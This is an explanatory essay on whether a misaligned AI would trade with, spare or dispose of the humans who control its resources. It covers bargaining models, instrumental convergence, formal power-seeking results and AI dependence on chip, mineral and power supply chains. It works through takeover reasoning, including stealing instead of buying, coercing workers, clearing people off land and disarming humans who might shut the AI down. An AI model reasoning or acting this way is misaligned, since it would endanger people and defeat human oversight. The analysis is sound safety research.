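# Whether AI systems would have reasons of self-interest to trade with, or preserve, the humans who control their resources

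## The claim and a rule for testing it

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence might do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Many researchers in the field worry that someone will build a system far more capable than any human, that its goals will differ from the ones its makers intended, and that people will lose control of it. How such a system would treat people depends partly on what it could gain from them. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied this as a bargaining problem between a self-interested AI and humans who control resources it needs.

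In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because machines could not exist without them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested this conjecture with a model in which AI systems that help people compete for replication with systems that do not. In the model, dependence on humans does not by itself favour helpfulness, because a line of AI systems that helps people bears the burden of doing so, while rival lines benefit from the same thriving human population. Helping gives a line an advantage only where people direct their support (restoring systems after a shared failure, for example) towards the systems that helped them. The model concerns natural selection, not deliberate choice, so it leaves open what a calculating AI would do. But it is a good reason to distrust the inference that machines will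 treat people well because they need them.

### The claim and its three parts

An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves another goal, not because one values the thing itself. A tenant who dislikes her landlord has an instrumental reason to pay the rent. A *misaligned AI* usually means an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Here the term has the stricter sense used by Thompson (2025) in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, an AI that gives human welfare no weight of its own. Thompson's running example is an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that humans own. Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has an inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, which is enough for bargaining theory to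 apply.

The strongest form of the claim does not assume that the AI has any goodwill. Thompson argues that an AI with any final goal does best by using as few resources as possible to achieve it. If buying a material such as zinc costs less than stealing it, even an AI with no regard for people will buy it. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, gives some reason to expect that an AI would want such goods. So a misaligned AI would pay or protect only the people whose contributions it could not get for less some other way, and only for as long as that remained true. The fate of everyone else would depend on how much their presence hindered its goal.

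That is really three claims, and they can be true or false separately:

- The AI trades with some people. They supply something, and it gives them money, safety or goods in return.
- The AI leaves some people alone. They supply nothing, but displacing them would cost more than it gained.
- The AI disregards the rest. It makes its plans without allowing for them, and they live or die according to where those plans lead.

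*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay that expects catastrophe to be unlikely, gives a similar list of alternatives to catastrophe: the AI would cooperate with people, purposely avoid them, or pay them no attention. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as humans across the board.) The essay's argument is that creatures with conflicting goals have often coexisted. Inattention may not belong on the list, because a builder who pays no attention to a field mouse may leave it in peace or may pour concrete on it.

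### Why an AI that cares is a different case

Suppose instead that the AI gives human welfare some weight, however slight. That could change its decision, because keeping people alive may require it to give up very little relative to what it could gain over a long future. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. It puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. The notes acknowledge that these figures are guesses. If they are roughly right, a slight preference for human survival could be enough to stop the AI from killing everyone through industrial growth, though not from killing people to help it seize power.

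This calculation doesn't matter to an AI with no such preference, since giving up even a billionth would be a loss with nothing to offset it. Mohseni distinguishes *exchange*, in which the AI gives people resources only to obtain what they provide, from *care*, in which it gives because their welfare matters to it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the automobile arrived, and that the horses still around after losing their economic use survive because some people like them. In Mohseni's terms, the population shrank when exchange no longer sustained it, and the remaining horses survive through care. An argument about one motive is not evidence about the other, so what follows assumes an AI without care unless stated otherwise.

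### What people have to offer

Four kinds of supplier matter. *Owners of capital* hold money, shares, chips and data centres. *Holders of minerals, land or energy* control physical inputs such as Thompson's zinc. *People who run logistics and repairs* keep goods moving and machines working; the restoration that Lo and Zhao model is largely this kind of work. *People who give political support* provide permission and legal protection, and those who could shut the AI down refrain from doing so. Thompson counts political power among the things an AI might want, along with chips, raw materials and labour, and the Redwood Research notes mention that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period.

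The last group belongs in a list of sellers, even though they often sell only their choice not to interfere. When an energy ministry could cut off a data centre and doesn't, it supplies the AI with something as real as a shipment of copper. One person can belong to several groups, like a minister with mining shares.

A person's occupation matters less than how they hold what the AI needs. At a copper mine, for example, shareholders abroad might have legal title, an armed company might control the gates, and forty engineers might know how to run the pumps that keep the lower levels from flooding.

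Legal title is a claim that depends on other people to enforce it. The shareholders can lose it without anyone touching the mine, through a forged transfer, a new statute, or courts that stop evicting trespassers. They then lose their bargaining position, because the AI was paying for the obedience of sheriffs and banks, and only nominally for the shareholders' consent.

Physical possession can continue after the courts stop functioning. The company at the gates loses possession through force, bribery or trickery, and whoever holds the gates next gains the same control. Possession gives more protection when the thing is harder to seize intact.

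Know-how cannot be physically carried off, and some of the engineers' skill is *tacit knowledge*, held by practitioners and not written down. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that skills and services mostly cannot be taken by force, because killing the weaker party and taking its belongings does not get the work done. Similarly, Thompson notes that an AI can steal the copper already in the yard but not next year's copper, which does not exist yet. However, know-how loses its price when a machine learns the job, and the engineers may have no say in that. Coercion also remains possible. Thompson considers an AI that enslaves people and feeds and educates them as far as doing so raises their output.

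### The rule

Three quantities decide how much the AI would be willing to pay for any of this.

- V is what the person's contribution is worth to the AI.
- R is the cost of replacing the contribution or doing without it.
- T is the expected cost of taking it by force, theft or deception, less anything else the AI gains by taking.

The most the AI would pay is the smallest of the three. Above V the purchase loses it money, above R it would sooner go elsewhere, and above T it would sooner take. On the other side stands the *lowest acceptable price*, the least the person will take for the contribution. For someone with no other income this is at least the cost of staying alive. A deal is possible only if

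lowest acceptable price < smallest of V, R and T.

This rule is ordinary bargaining logic, not a published theorem. Mohseni's formal model uses the same logic in different notation. In that model, the AI can produce a fraction θ of its full output without people, so human cooperation adds at most 1 − θ, and an AI that does not care about people will give up at most that share of resources to secure it. If the AI could produce 90 per cent alone, people as a whole could get no more than a tenth. Mohseni then adds the damage people could do if talks failed, which raises the limit. The rule above accounts for that damage by treating forbearance as a contribution with its own V.

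Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair crew keeps a set of cooling plants running. Its work is worth 100 to the AI (V). Training and equipping a substitute would cost 80 (R). Forcing the crew to work would cost 60, including guards, sabotage and slow work (T). The crew will not work for less than 10. The smallest of V, R and T is 60, so the AI would pay up to 60, and the two can agree on any price between 10 and 60.

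Then a cheap repair robot comes on the market and R falls to 5. The AI would now pay at most 5 and the crew needs 10, so they can no longer make a deal, even though the crew is as skilled as before, its work is still worth 100, and coercing it is just as expensive. The table adds two further changes, each made separately to the original numbers.

| What changes | V | R | T | Most the AI would pay | Lowest price | Result |
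|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 10 | Deal between 10 and 60 |
| A robot can do the repairs | 100 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 10 | No deal; the AI uses the robot |
| An equally good crew offers to work for 12 | 100 | 12 | 60 | 12 | 10 | Deal between 10 and 12 |
| Seizing the depot also yields parts worth 55 | 100 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 | No deal; the AI takes |

The two failures have different consequences for the crew. After the robot arrives, the AI has no further dealings with the crew, who are then in the same position as the people who sell nothing. After the parts arrive at the depot, the crew become a target. Mohseni proves a version of the competing-crew case, in which the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups. Each group then gets only what it would have had with no agreement, however badly the AI needs the input.

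The rule sets a maximum price, and the actual price may be well below it. In the original case, an even split of the gain would put the price at 35. Mohseni shows that as the AI's bargaining power grows, people's share falls towards the greater of what keeps them working and what they would have had if talks had failed. That would put the crew near 10. If they earned 30 before the AI arrived, they are now much poorer, even though the bargain is voluntary and benefits both sides. Comparative advantage, the principle that even the weaker producer has something it should specialise in, does not prevent this. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that the principle determines who should do which task without determining what anyone gets paid.

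A separate test applies to people who sell nothing. The AI leaves them alone only while removing them costs more than the resources they use are worth to it. Suppose a village occupies land worth 20 to the AI, and clearing it would cost 30. The AI leaves the village alone, but clears it if better machinery lowers the cost to 15. Soares puts the test in terms of energy, arguing that an indifferent AI has reason to consume the living world if it contains more energy than it takes to extract. The sun's far greater energy doesn't change this, because the AI can have both. He adds that removing people might also benefit the AI because people who have built one superintelligence could build another that competes with it.

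How much an AI would gain by killing humans is disputed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Even a slight drawback could outweigh a gain that small, but the drawbacks for a very capable AI could be small too. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI that can operate away from Earth has less reason to fight over land, power stations or control of its off switch. It would therefore gain less by taking what people occupy. This argument does not cover accidental harm, in which heat or pollution from the AI's industry kills people without the AI ever deciding to remove them. Sparing people would then require the AI to give up some resources, and the test becomes whether it has any reason to do so. Thompson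 suggests that people might pay it to pollute less, which would at least require them to own something it wanted.

### From mutual benefit to an actual deal

The most common mistake in this area is to assume that trade will happen because it would benefit both sides. The rule helps us avoid one version of this mistake. In Thompson's simplest model, both sides gain from trading zinc, but the AI gains more from stealing it, so it steals when people cannot credibly punish theft. To predict whether the AI will trade, we therefore have to compare trade with theft rather than with no trade.

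Passing the rule does not guarantee trade either. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria every day for about five dollars' worth of sugar, while a human cleaner costs around 35 dollars an hour. The ants would get food, the cafeteria would save money, and humans could not get the floor cleaned by force. Humans still do not trade with ants because, Grace argues, neither side can tell the other what it wants or what it would give in return. She thinks this obstacle would not arise with AI, which can talk to people well. But she acknowledges that people may one day have less to offer an AI than ants could offer humans.

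Being able to talk does not solve the problem of trust. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a laboratory whose AI offers a bargain. If the laboratory lets it grow into a superintelligence, it will reserve a good part of the universe for the kind of future that people would want. A reckless competitor is two months from building a second AI that would destroy both the humans and the first AI, so both sides have strong reason to agree. But the laboratory cannot tell whether the AI will keep its word once it is powerful, is lying, or is mistaken about what it will later choose. Even an honest AI would have no way to prove its honesty, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the laboratory should turn the offer down.

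## Whether an AI would want more resources, and how many

People can sell an AI copper, repairs or political permission only if it has a use for them. If it has none, it would pay nothing for them, however hard they would be to replace. But an AI with no use for copper would also have no reason to steal it. People who expect an AI to trade and people who expect it to plunder therefore both assume that it would want much of what humans have.

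### Why most goals make resources useful

The classic argument for that assumption comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will operate unless something explicitly counteracts them.

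Omohundro's favourite example is a robot that cares only about winning at chess. In a 2008 conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said such a robot would want more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. It would have no built-in concern about whom it hurt in getting them. The talk mentions stealing but not trade. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he listed "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways to get what others own. There the chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors and might rob a bank to get it, so one harmless-looking goal gives it reasons both to steal and to trade.

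The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he defined instrumental values as convergent when "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He inferred that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Much of the later dispute is about that inference.

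Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would want vast resources, even if it had enough computers to run its own mind and no rivals to impress, unlike humans, who often accumulate wealth for status. He reasoned that with mature technology it could use almost any matter and energy for some purpose, such as faster computing, backup systems or stronger defences. Expanding would also take far less effort. Once the AI had built and launched one probe that could copy itself, the copies would do the rest, so even a slight benefit would make expansion worthwhile. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to work out better arrangements for that planet and to guard it.

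Bostrom allows for exceptions. A latecomer may find that rivals have already claimed everything within reach, and an AI without efficient ways of gathering and converting resources may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. The second exception is important here because an AI that still relies on people to dig its ore and mend its machines probably lacks some of the technology that Bostrom's argument assumes. His case for unlimited acquisition is therefore weaker for an AI that still needs suppliers than for one that doesn't.

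### The region model

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model to study when an agent would leave alone a part of the world it doesn't care about, such as the part where people live.

Their world consists of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent takes one action in each region, and the action and the region's present state together determine its next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it puts there, and its actions can use up resources or yield new ones. Technology counts as a resource along with matter and energy, because it makes new actions possible. The agent can always do nothing, at no cost. When it stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

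U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

From all the plans that its resources allow, it picks one with the highest total.

Now suppose that people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to h, meaning that its score for h is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and has no permanent cost. Solar panels are their illustration, since building them takes energy that the panels later pay back. They then prove three theorems:

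- If region h offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent can spare from an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan gathers resources in h.
- If the resources gained from h would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then every optimal plan gathers resources in h.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about h, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in h.

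An AI agent may leave a region alone because it would lose more than it gained by taking the region's resources, because it has no use for them, or because it cares enough about what is there.

Their toy example, the Bit Universe, illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each (the numbers are invented). The agent cares about region g, which reads 0000. People live in region h, which reads 0110, and they like it that way.

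Using g alone, the agent has to burn two bits to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all of h, it gets four units of energy and ends with four 1s. It therefore burns h. If it also placed a value of 1 on keeping h exactly as it was, it would still burn h, because the two extra 1s are worth more. If that value were 3, it would leave h alone, because two 1s plus 3 makes 5, which is more than 4.

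Suppose instead that the agent is again indifferent to h but needs two 1s in g and gains nothing from more. It can get them without touching h, so the theorem that it must burn h no longer applies, though the theorem that it may burn h still does. Burning h and sparing it are now equally good plans. The model doesn't determine which the agent will choose, so people in h could not count on being spared.

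The model leaves out resistance. In it, burning bits uses no resources and nobody in h fights back, whereas real people defend mines and cut power lines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that resistance or any other drawback would make Earth not worth stripping, and they give figures for the energy test described earlier. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning everything that grows on a square metre would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so in the long run the surface is worth more than the forest on it. These figures measure only what the AI would gain. What it would lose in taking the land depends on how strong it is relative to the people living there, which the model takes as given. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves describe the model as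 simple. Its agent is a perfect maximiser that stands outside the world it acts on, and other agents enter only as things whose behaviour it can predict.

### When more options are worth having

The appeal of resources rests on a simple inequality. Let A be the set of things an agent can do now, and let B contain everything in A and more besides. Then

the best value attainable in B ≥ the best value attainable in A

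because the agent can always ignore the additions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on this when they reason that resources only widen an agent's freedom of action and so can't hurt it.

The inequality is true but proves less than it seems to. "At least as good" includes "exactly as good", so the extra options may be worth nothing. It also assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get them. If moving from A to B means giving up c, the agent should move only if the improvement is greater than c. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that power with no drawbacks is useful in the same sense as birthday candles with no drawbacks, and nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will wield birthday candles. He adds that more options take longer to think through, and that others may resent whoever has them and start to compete.

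Extra options can even harm an agent when someone else responds to what the agent is able to do. Gallow describes an AI called Sia that wants only paperclips. Yesterday, a predictor who has studied her program and is never wrong gave her 100 paperclips if he foresaw that she would hand one back at the end of the game, and none otherwise. Before deciding whether to hand one back, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what he predicted.

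If Sia saves the 90 and learns the prediction, she has no reason to hand anything back, because the 100 are already hers or already lost. The predictor foresaw this, so she ends with nothing. If she gives up the 90 to stay ignorant, she will hand one back, because doing so is good evidence that she received the 100. (Gallow assumes here that she chooses whichever act would be the best news about her situation, though he says nothing depends on this.) She ends with 9. But if she could remove the option of keeping the last paperclip in advance, she would end with 99, so she does best with fewer options. An AI that deals with suppliers might likewise gain by giving up the ability to cheat them, if they could see that it had done so.

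Gallow also objects to how formal work in this area describes outcomes, including the work of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which defines power as having more options available and treats it as useful for most goals. He notes that both describe outcomes without recording which choice led to them, so an agent in these models can care about the outcome but not about what it did to reach it. This leaves out, for example, an AI that values the act of calculating π and would rather not stop to turn humanity into raw material. The objection has less force for an agent that cares only about the final state of the world, like the paperclip makers in most of these arguments.

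### Agents with random desires

In his definition, Bostrom infers that an agent will probably pursue what would help it. Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. Having a billion dollars would help him, he writes, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more than the money it might bring. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the time, money and effort it takes, the chance of failure, and what else the agent could be doing.

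Some people have replied to Gallow that anything a superintelligence did would have only small drawbacks for it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is making a claim about the agent's desires. Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without any such claim. Gallow's answer seems logically right, although it is hard to think of many goals for which using less energy to get the same result would be a drawback.

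Gallow then tests the conclusion by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out, representing how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Every number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the others. Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If her only choices are to seize a mine or leave it alone, she has an even chance of preferring to seize it.

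With more options, or several choices in a row, he does find some biases. Sia somewhat favours acts that leave less to chance, though in an example with three acts, her probability of choosing each one ranges only from about 29 to 38 per cent. In many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. She also favours choices that lead to further choices.

The preference for further choices comes closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes, and she is no more likely to want one than another, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she will wait. Waiting keeps her options open, which is roughly what money does, but Gallow shows that this preference isn't the same as a preference for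 safety or wealth. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and choose again if she survives, the same bias favours the roulette.

These results weaken the case for inferring that an AI would want more resources when we know nothing about its goals. They are less informative about the AI systems companies would build, because Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument. He acknowledges that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Values assigned at random to whole worlds will hardly ever follow a pattern such as "the more of this, the better", but a company that trains an AI to increase its profits is trying to produce that pattern. If the company succeeds, the AI has a reason to want more capital, and we can infer this from what we know about its goal. Gallow concludes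 that we need careful empirical work on what future systems will want.

### How much is enough

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an action serves a goal only in comparison with some other action. Acquiring an extreme amount of resources would serve nearly any goal when compared with acquiring none, but only the goals that need the extra resources when compared with acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

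Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett, who is more likely to achieve almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This would matter only if Brett had to choose between the two. Similarly, an AI's reason to prefer vast resources to none is dangerous only when those are its only options, and Sharadin observes that we could prevent that situation by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income. A reason to prefer vast resources to moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but Sharadin denies that most goals give an AI such a reason.

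Bostrom had already considered a similarly modest goal, making exactly 32 paperclips, and argued that an AI with this goal might still acquire resources without limit. It could never be certain that it had made 32 good paperclips, so it could keep checking them and use more resources to make each check more reliable. Sharadin's gum buyer could presumably have the same kind of doubt about whether the purchase was really gum. But Bostrom says the AI would continue only if doing so had no relevant downside and it expected no other action to achieve more.

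Whether an AI should seize more resources depends mostly on how risky seizing them is. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in a million chance that something is wrong with its paperclips, and a second laboratory would halve that chance. The gain is one chance in two million. If seizing the laboratory carried a one in 100,000 risk that people would respond by destroying the AI and its paperclips, the risk would be twenty times the gain, and the AI should buy the laboratory or do without. If seizing it were perfectly safe, even this tiny gain would be reason enough to take it.

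An AI with a limited goal would thus still want more resources, but so weakly that a slight drawback would deter it. Whether this protects people depends on the source of the remaining risk to its goal. If the risk comes mostly from people, who might one day melt down the paperclips, a cautious AI has a reason to disarm them.

### Three goals and their suppliers

Suppose an AI makes electric motors and buys one load of copper a month from a smelter that people run. It could build its own automatic smelter for 600 and save 10 a month (these figures are also invented). How it treats the people at the smelter depends on which of three goals it has.

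| Goal | How long it needs copper | What its own smelter would save | Does it build one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 1,000 motors, which takes ten loads | 10 months | 100 | No |
| Make as many motors as possible this year | 12 months | 120 | No |
| Make as many motors as possible, with no end date | Indefinitely | More than 600 after five years | Yes |

With the fixed goal, the AI buys from the smelter for ten months. The eleventh load is worth almost nothing to it, except perhaps as a spare, so from then on the workers effectively have nothing to sell and the AI would stop paying them. But it also has very little use for the land they live on, so it would gain hardly anything by clearing them away.

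Because of the deadline, the AI won't invest in anything that would only help it after December, so it has no reason to replace the smelter and may pay well for quick delivery. Gallow gives a similar example, in which Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the milk. The drawback for suppliers is that the AI doesn't care what happens after the deadline. It has no reason to avoid poisoning the river for the following decade, and by the last day of the year it no longer needs the smelter's goodwill.

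An AI with the unlimited goal never stops needing copper, so any saving on copper continues indefinitely. Such savings will eventually justify almost any investment, including one that makes the supplier unnecessary. In terms of the earlier rule, the goal that keeps V high also gives the AI a reason to lower R, the cost of replacing people, and T, the cost of taking from them. The AI also has a use for the land the smelter occupies.

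Impatience works differently from a deadline. Bostrom points out that an AI that cares less about the distant future should discount the later costs of expanding along with the later benefits, so if a new probe would be worth launching today, a similar one will be worth launching in a hundred million years. Impatience can still rule out investments that pay off slowly. If the AI with the unlimited goal discounts the future by 5 per cent a month, savings of 10 a month for ever are worth only 200 to it now, so it won't spend 600 to get them and will keep buying from the human smelter as long as prices stay the same.

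A real AI might have several goals at once, in which case the limited ones offer less reassurance. Once it has made the 1,000 motors it wants, even a weak desire for an unlimited amount of something else will determine how it uses its remaining resources.

### Wanting more and seizing it

An AI that tends to acquire resources need not plan to seize everything, even if it wants a great deal. Omohundro's drives are tendencies that other considerations can outweigh, and his 2013 list of methods for acquiring resources begins with trade. Bostrom says that convergence lets us predict which instrumental values an AI will pursue but not the particular actions it will take. He also gives an example of a convergent goal that involves handing over money, which is that people with very different aims all have reason to file their tax returns because it keeps them out of trouble.

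Others go further and claim that trade and cooperation are themselves convergent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute versions of this view to Waser and to Hall, who expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because they would gain from cooperating. They reply that their agent would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force or other means. They consider it reasonable to expect cooperation as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI that wants to calculate as many decimals of π as it can. It may cooperate with people for years, but it will stop as soon as it expects to calculate more decimals by destroying them.

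## Which human contributions an AI cannot replace

How long an AI would go on cooperating with people depends largely on R, the cost of replacing what they contribute or doing without it. To estimate R for a particular group, list the ways in which the AI could manage without that group, work out the cost of each, and take the cheapest. The cost of each way is roughly

cost of the substitute + output lost while waiting for it + expected loss if it fails

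Suppose technicians keep a chip factory running, and its output is worth 10 a month to the AI. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that any substitute for the technicians would eventually work. Training another crew would cost 20 and take a year, during which the AI would lose output worth 120, for a total of 140. Developing repair robots would cost 60 and take two years, during which the AI would lose output worth 240, for a total of 300. Giving up the factory would cost 500. R is the lowest of these figures, 140.

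Suppose the AI develops the robots while the technicians are still at work. It loses no output in the meantime, so R falls to 60, and once the robots are ready, R is only the cost of running them. Losing the technicians could therefore set the AI back a great deal tomorrow but only a little in three years. People who disagree about whether AI "needs" humans are often thinking about different dates.

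### What keeps an AI running

Most advanced AI runs on specialised chips in data centres, which usually draw their electricity from a grid. No company could cut the power to every data centre in the world, but a local utility can often cut it to one that it supplies. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study of the skilled trades by the think tank CSIS, estimates that adding capacity takes about 5 person-years of human work per megawatt of new data centre and 6 per megawatt of generation. A site with 100,000 chips drawing a kilowatt each needs 100 megawatts, so building it and its power supply would take around 1,100 person-years.

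Almost all of that power turns into heat, so the cooling system has to work whenever the chips do. Many manufacturers sell pumps and chillers, and a data centre can buy from another if one refuses. Repair technicians also work for many different employers, but they have to be on site, so substitutes are harder to find at short notice.

The chips come from far fewer places. A handful of factories make the most advanced ones, mostly those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. The blog essay *The Silicon Leash* estimates that such a factory costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Each factory needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, which use parts from more than 5,000 suppliers and sell for $180–380 million each.

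Some of those suppliers are as hard to replace as ASML. According to *The Machine Behind AI*, an online map of the supply chain, the German companies Zeiss SMT and Trumpf are the only ones that can make certain components of ASML's machines. The supply of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips looks safer, since three companies make it, but all three depend on TSMC for packaging.

Chip-makers also need minerals. They melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a town of 2,200 people in North Carolina. According to USGS (2026), the American geological survey, two companies produced this quartz there in 2025, and at least one sent its product overseas for further processing. According to Konvoy's *Semiconductor’s Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), an investor's newsletter and so a weaker source, two Spruce Pine mines supply 70 to 90 per cent of the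 quartz used for semiconductors. Production of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, is even more concentrated. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) attributes 99 per cent of primary low-purity production to China, whose government introduced export controls in August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024.

All of this has to be transported. When Hurricane Helene hit Spruce Pine in September 2024, the two mining companies there halted operations, and floods destroyed more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line. Konvoy describes a brief scare about the world's chip supply. An AI could usually find another shipping or trucking company, because those industries have many owners, but there was no other railway to Spruce Pine.

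A high market share doesn't by itself make R high. The Machine Behind AI distinguishes suppliers that are central, because many others depend on them, from suppliers that are irreplaceable. For example, Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium until the 2010s, and there are new projects in at least five countries, so losing China's supply would probably mean delay and higher prices rather than a permanent loss of gallium. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) ranks China first in 2023 for 39 of the 74 minerals it produced, but gives it a much smaller share of the world's reserves, between 20 and 52 per cent. Much of the ore is in other countries, and what they lack is mainly mines and refineries. By contrast, any replacement supplier of Zeiss's mirrors would have no experience of making them.

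### How long the chips would last

Suppose every human died and left behind a site with 100,000 working chips. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, about 48,000 (100,000 × 0.9^7) would still work after seven years.

The 10 per cent failure rate is assumed, not measured. The research group AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. If chips lasted five years on average and failed at a steady rate, the site would lose about 18 per cent of them a year.

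| Years without new chips | Left at 10% a year | Left at 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 82,000 |
| 3 | 73,000 | 55,000 |
| 7 | 48,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 35,000 | 14,000 |

The true figures might be better than those in either column. Companies often retire chips because newer ones do more work, and an AI that couldn't get newer ones would have good reason to keep the old ones cool and run them gently. It could also improve its software. With 48,000 chips left, it could do as much as before if each task took a little under half as much computing as it used to.

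A power failure would matter much sooner than chip failures. If 10 per cent of the chips fail each year, only about 400 of the 100,000 will have failed two weeks after everyone's death. If the grid goes down that day and nothing can restart it, the other 99,600 will stop at once. Nobody knows how long a modern grid would run without staff, but it would have to run for years before failing chips became the bigger problem. The AI could protect part of the site with solar panels, which typically last 25 years or more, and batteries. Chip failures would again be the limit for that part.

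### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. In January 2026 she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with enough chips, industry and robots to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

This requires much more than keeping the power on. At first the AI systems might make room for more copies of themselves by shrinking their software, but to keep growing they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and construct buildings and power stations. They would eventually run short of some materials and have to invent ways around the shortage. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own factories, or with geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks today's systems clearly lack these abilities.

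Cotra also distinguishes what an AI can do from what it has been deployed to do. An AI might be able to maintain a power station through robots while the station's owners still employ people to do the work. If those people died, the AI would know how to maintain the station but might have no robots there. She expects this gap to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because its companies are keen on technology and lightly regulated, will race to automate their own work, and can take over parts of the supply chain that lag behind. That seems reasonable for chip factories but less obvious for a zinc mine or a railway, whose owners have less to gain from automating quickly.

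In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages that a sector of the economy would pass through:

- *Adequacy*: machines alone can produce something, however little.
- *Parity*: losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the humans.
- *Supremacy*: removing the humans would raise output.

Cotra thinks no major sector has reached adequacy. Without people, the combine harvesters on the world's farms would stand still and output would fall by 100 per cent. She guesses that losing the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other.

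For the same reason, people can still matter a lot after parity. Suppose better machines could produce 40 per cent of the present harvest on their own. Losing the people would reduce the harvest by 60 per cent and losing the machines would reduce it by perhaps 95 per cent, so farming would be past parity even though more than half the harvest still depended on people. Human help becomes worthless only at supremacy, which computers have reached in chess, where a human partner no longer improves their play.

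Cotra applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked if it were already there. She guesses that parity might follow a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Production would come later because it needs robots and a very wide range of physical skills, so an AI company's researchers would become easy to replace before its electricians.

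An AI with adequate production would not quite be self-sufficient. The site in the example loses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips in the first year. If machines working alone could make 1,000 chips a year, production would be adequate, but the stock would still shrink to about 10,000 chips, the level at which yearly losses would equal the new supply. To keep its stock at 100,000, the AI would need to make 10,000 chips a year, ten times as many.

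### Ten years or fifty

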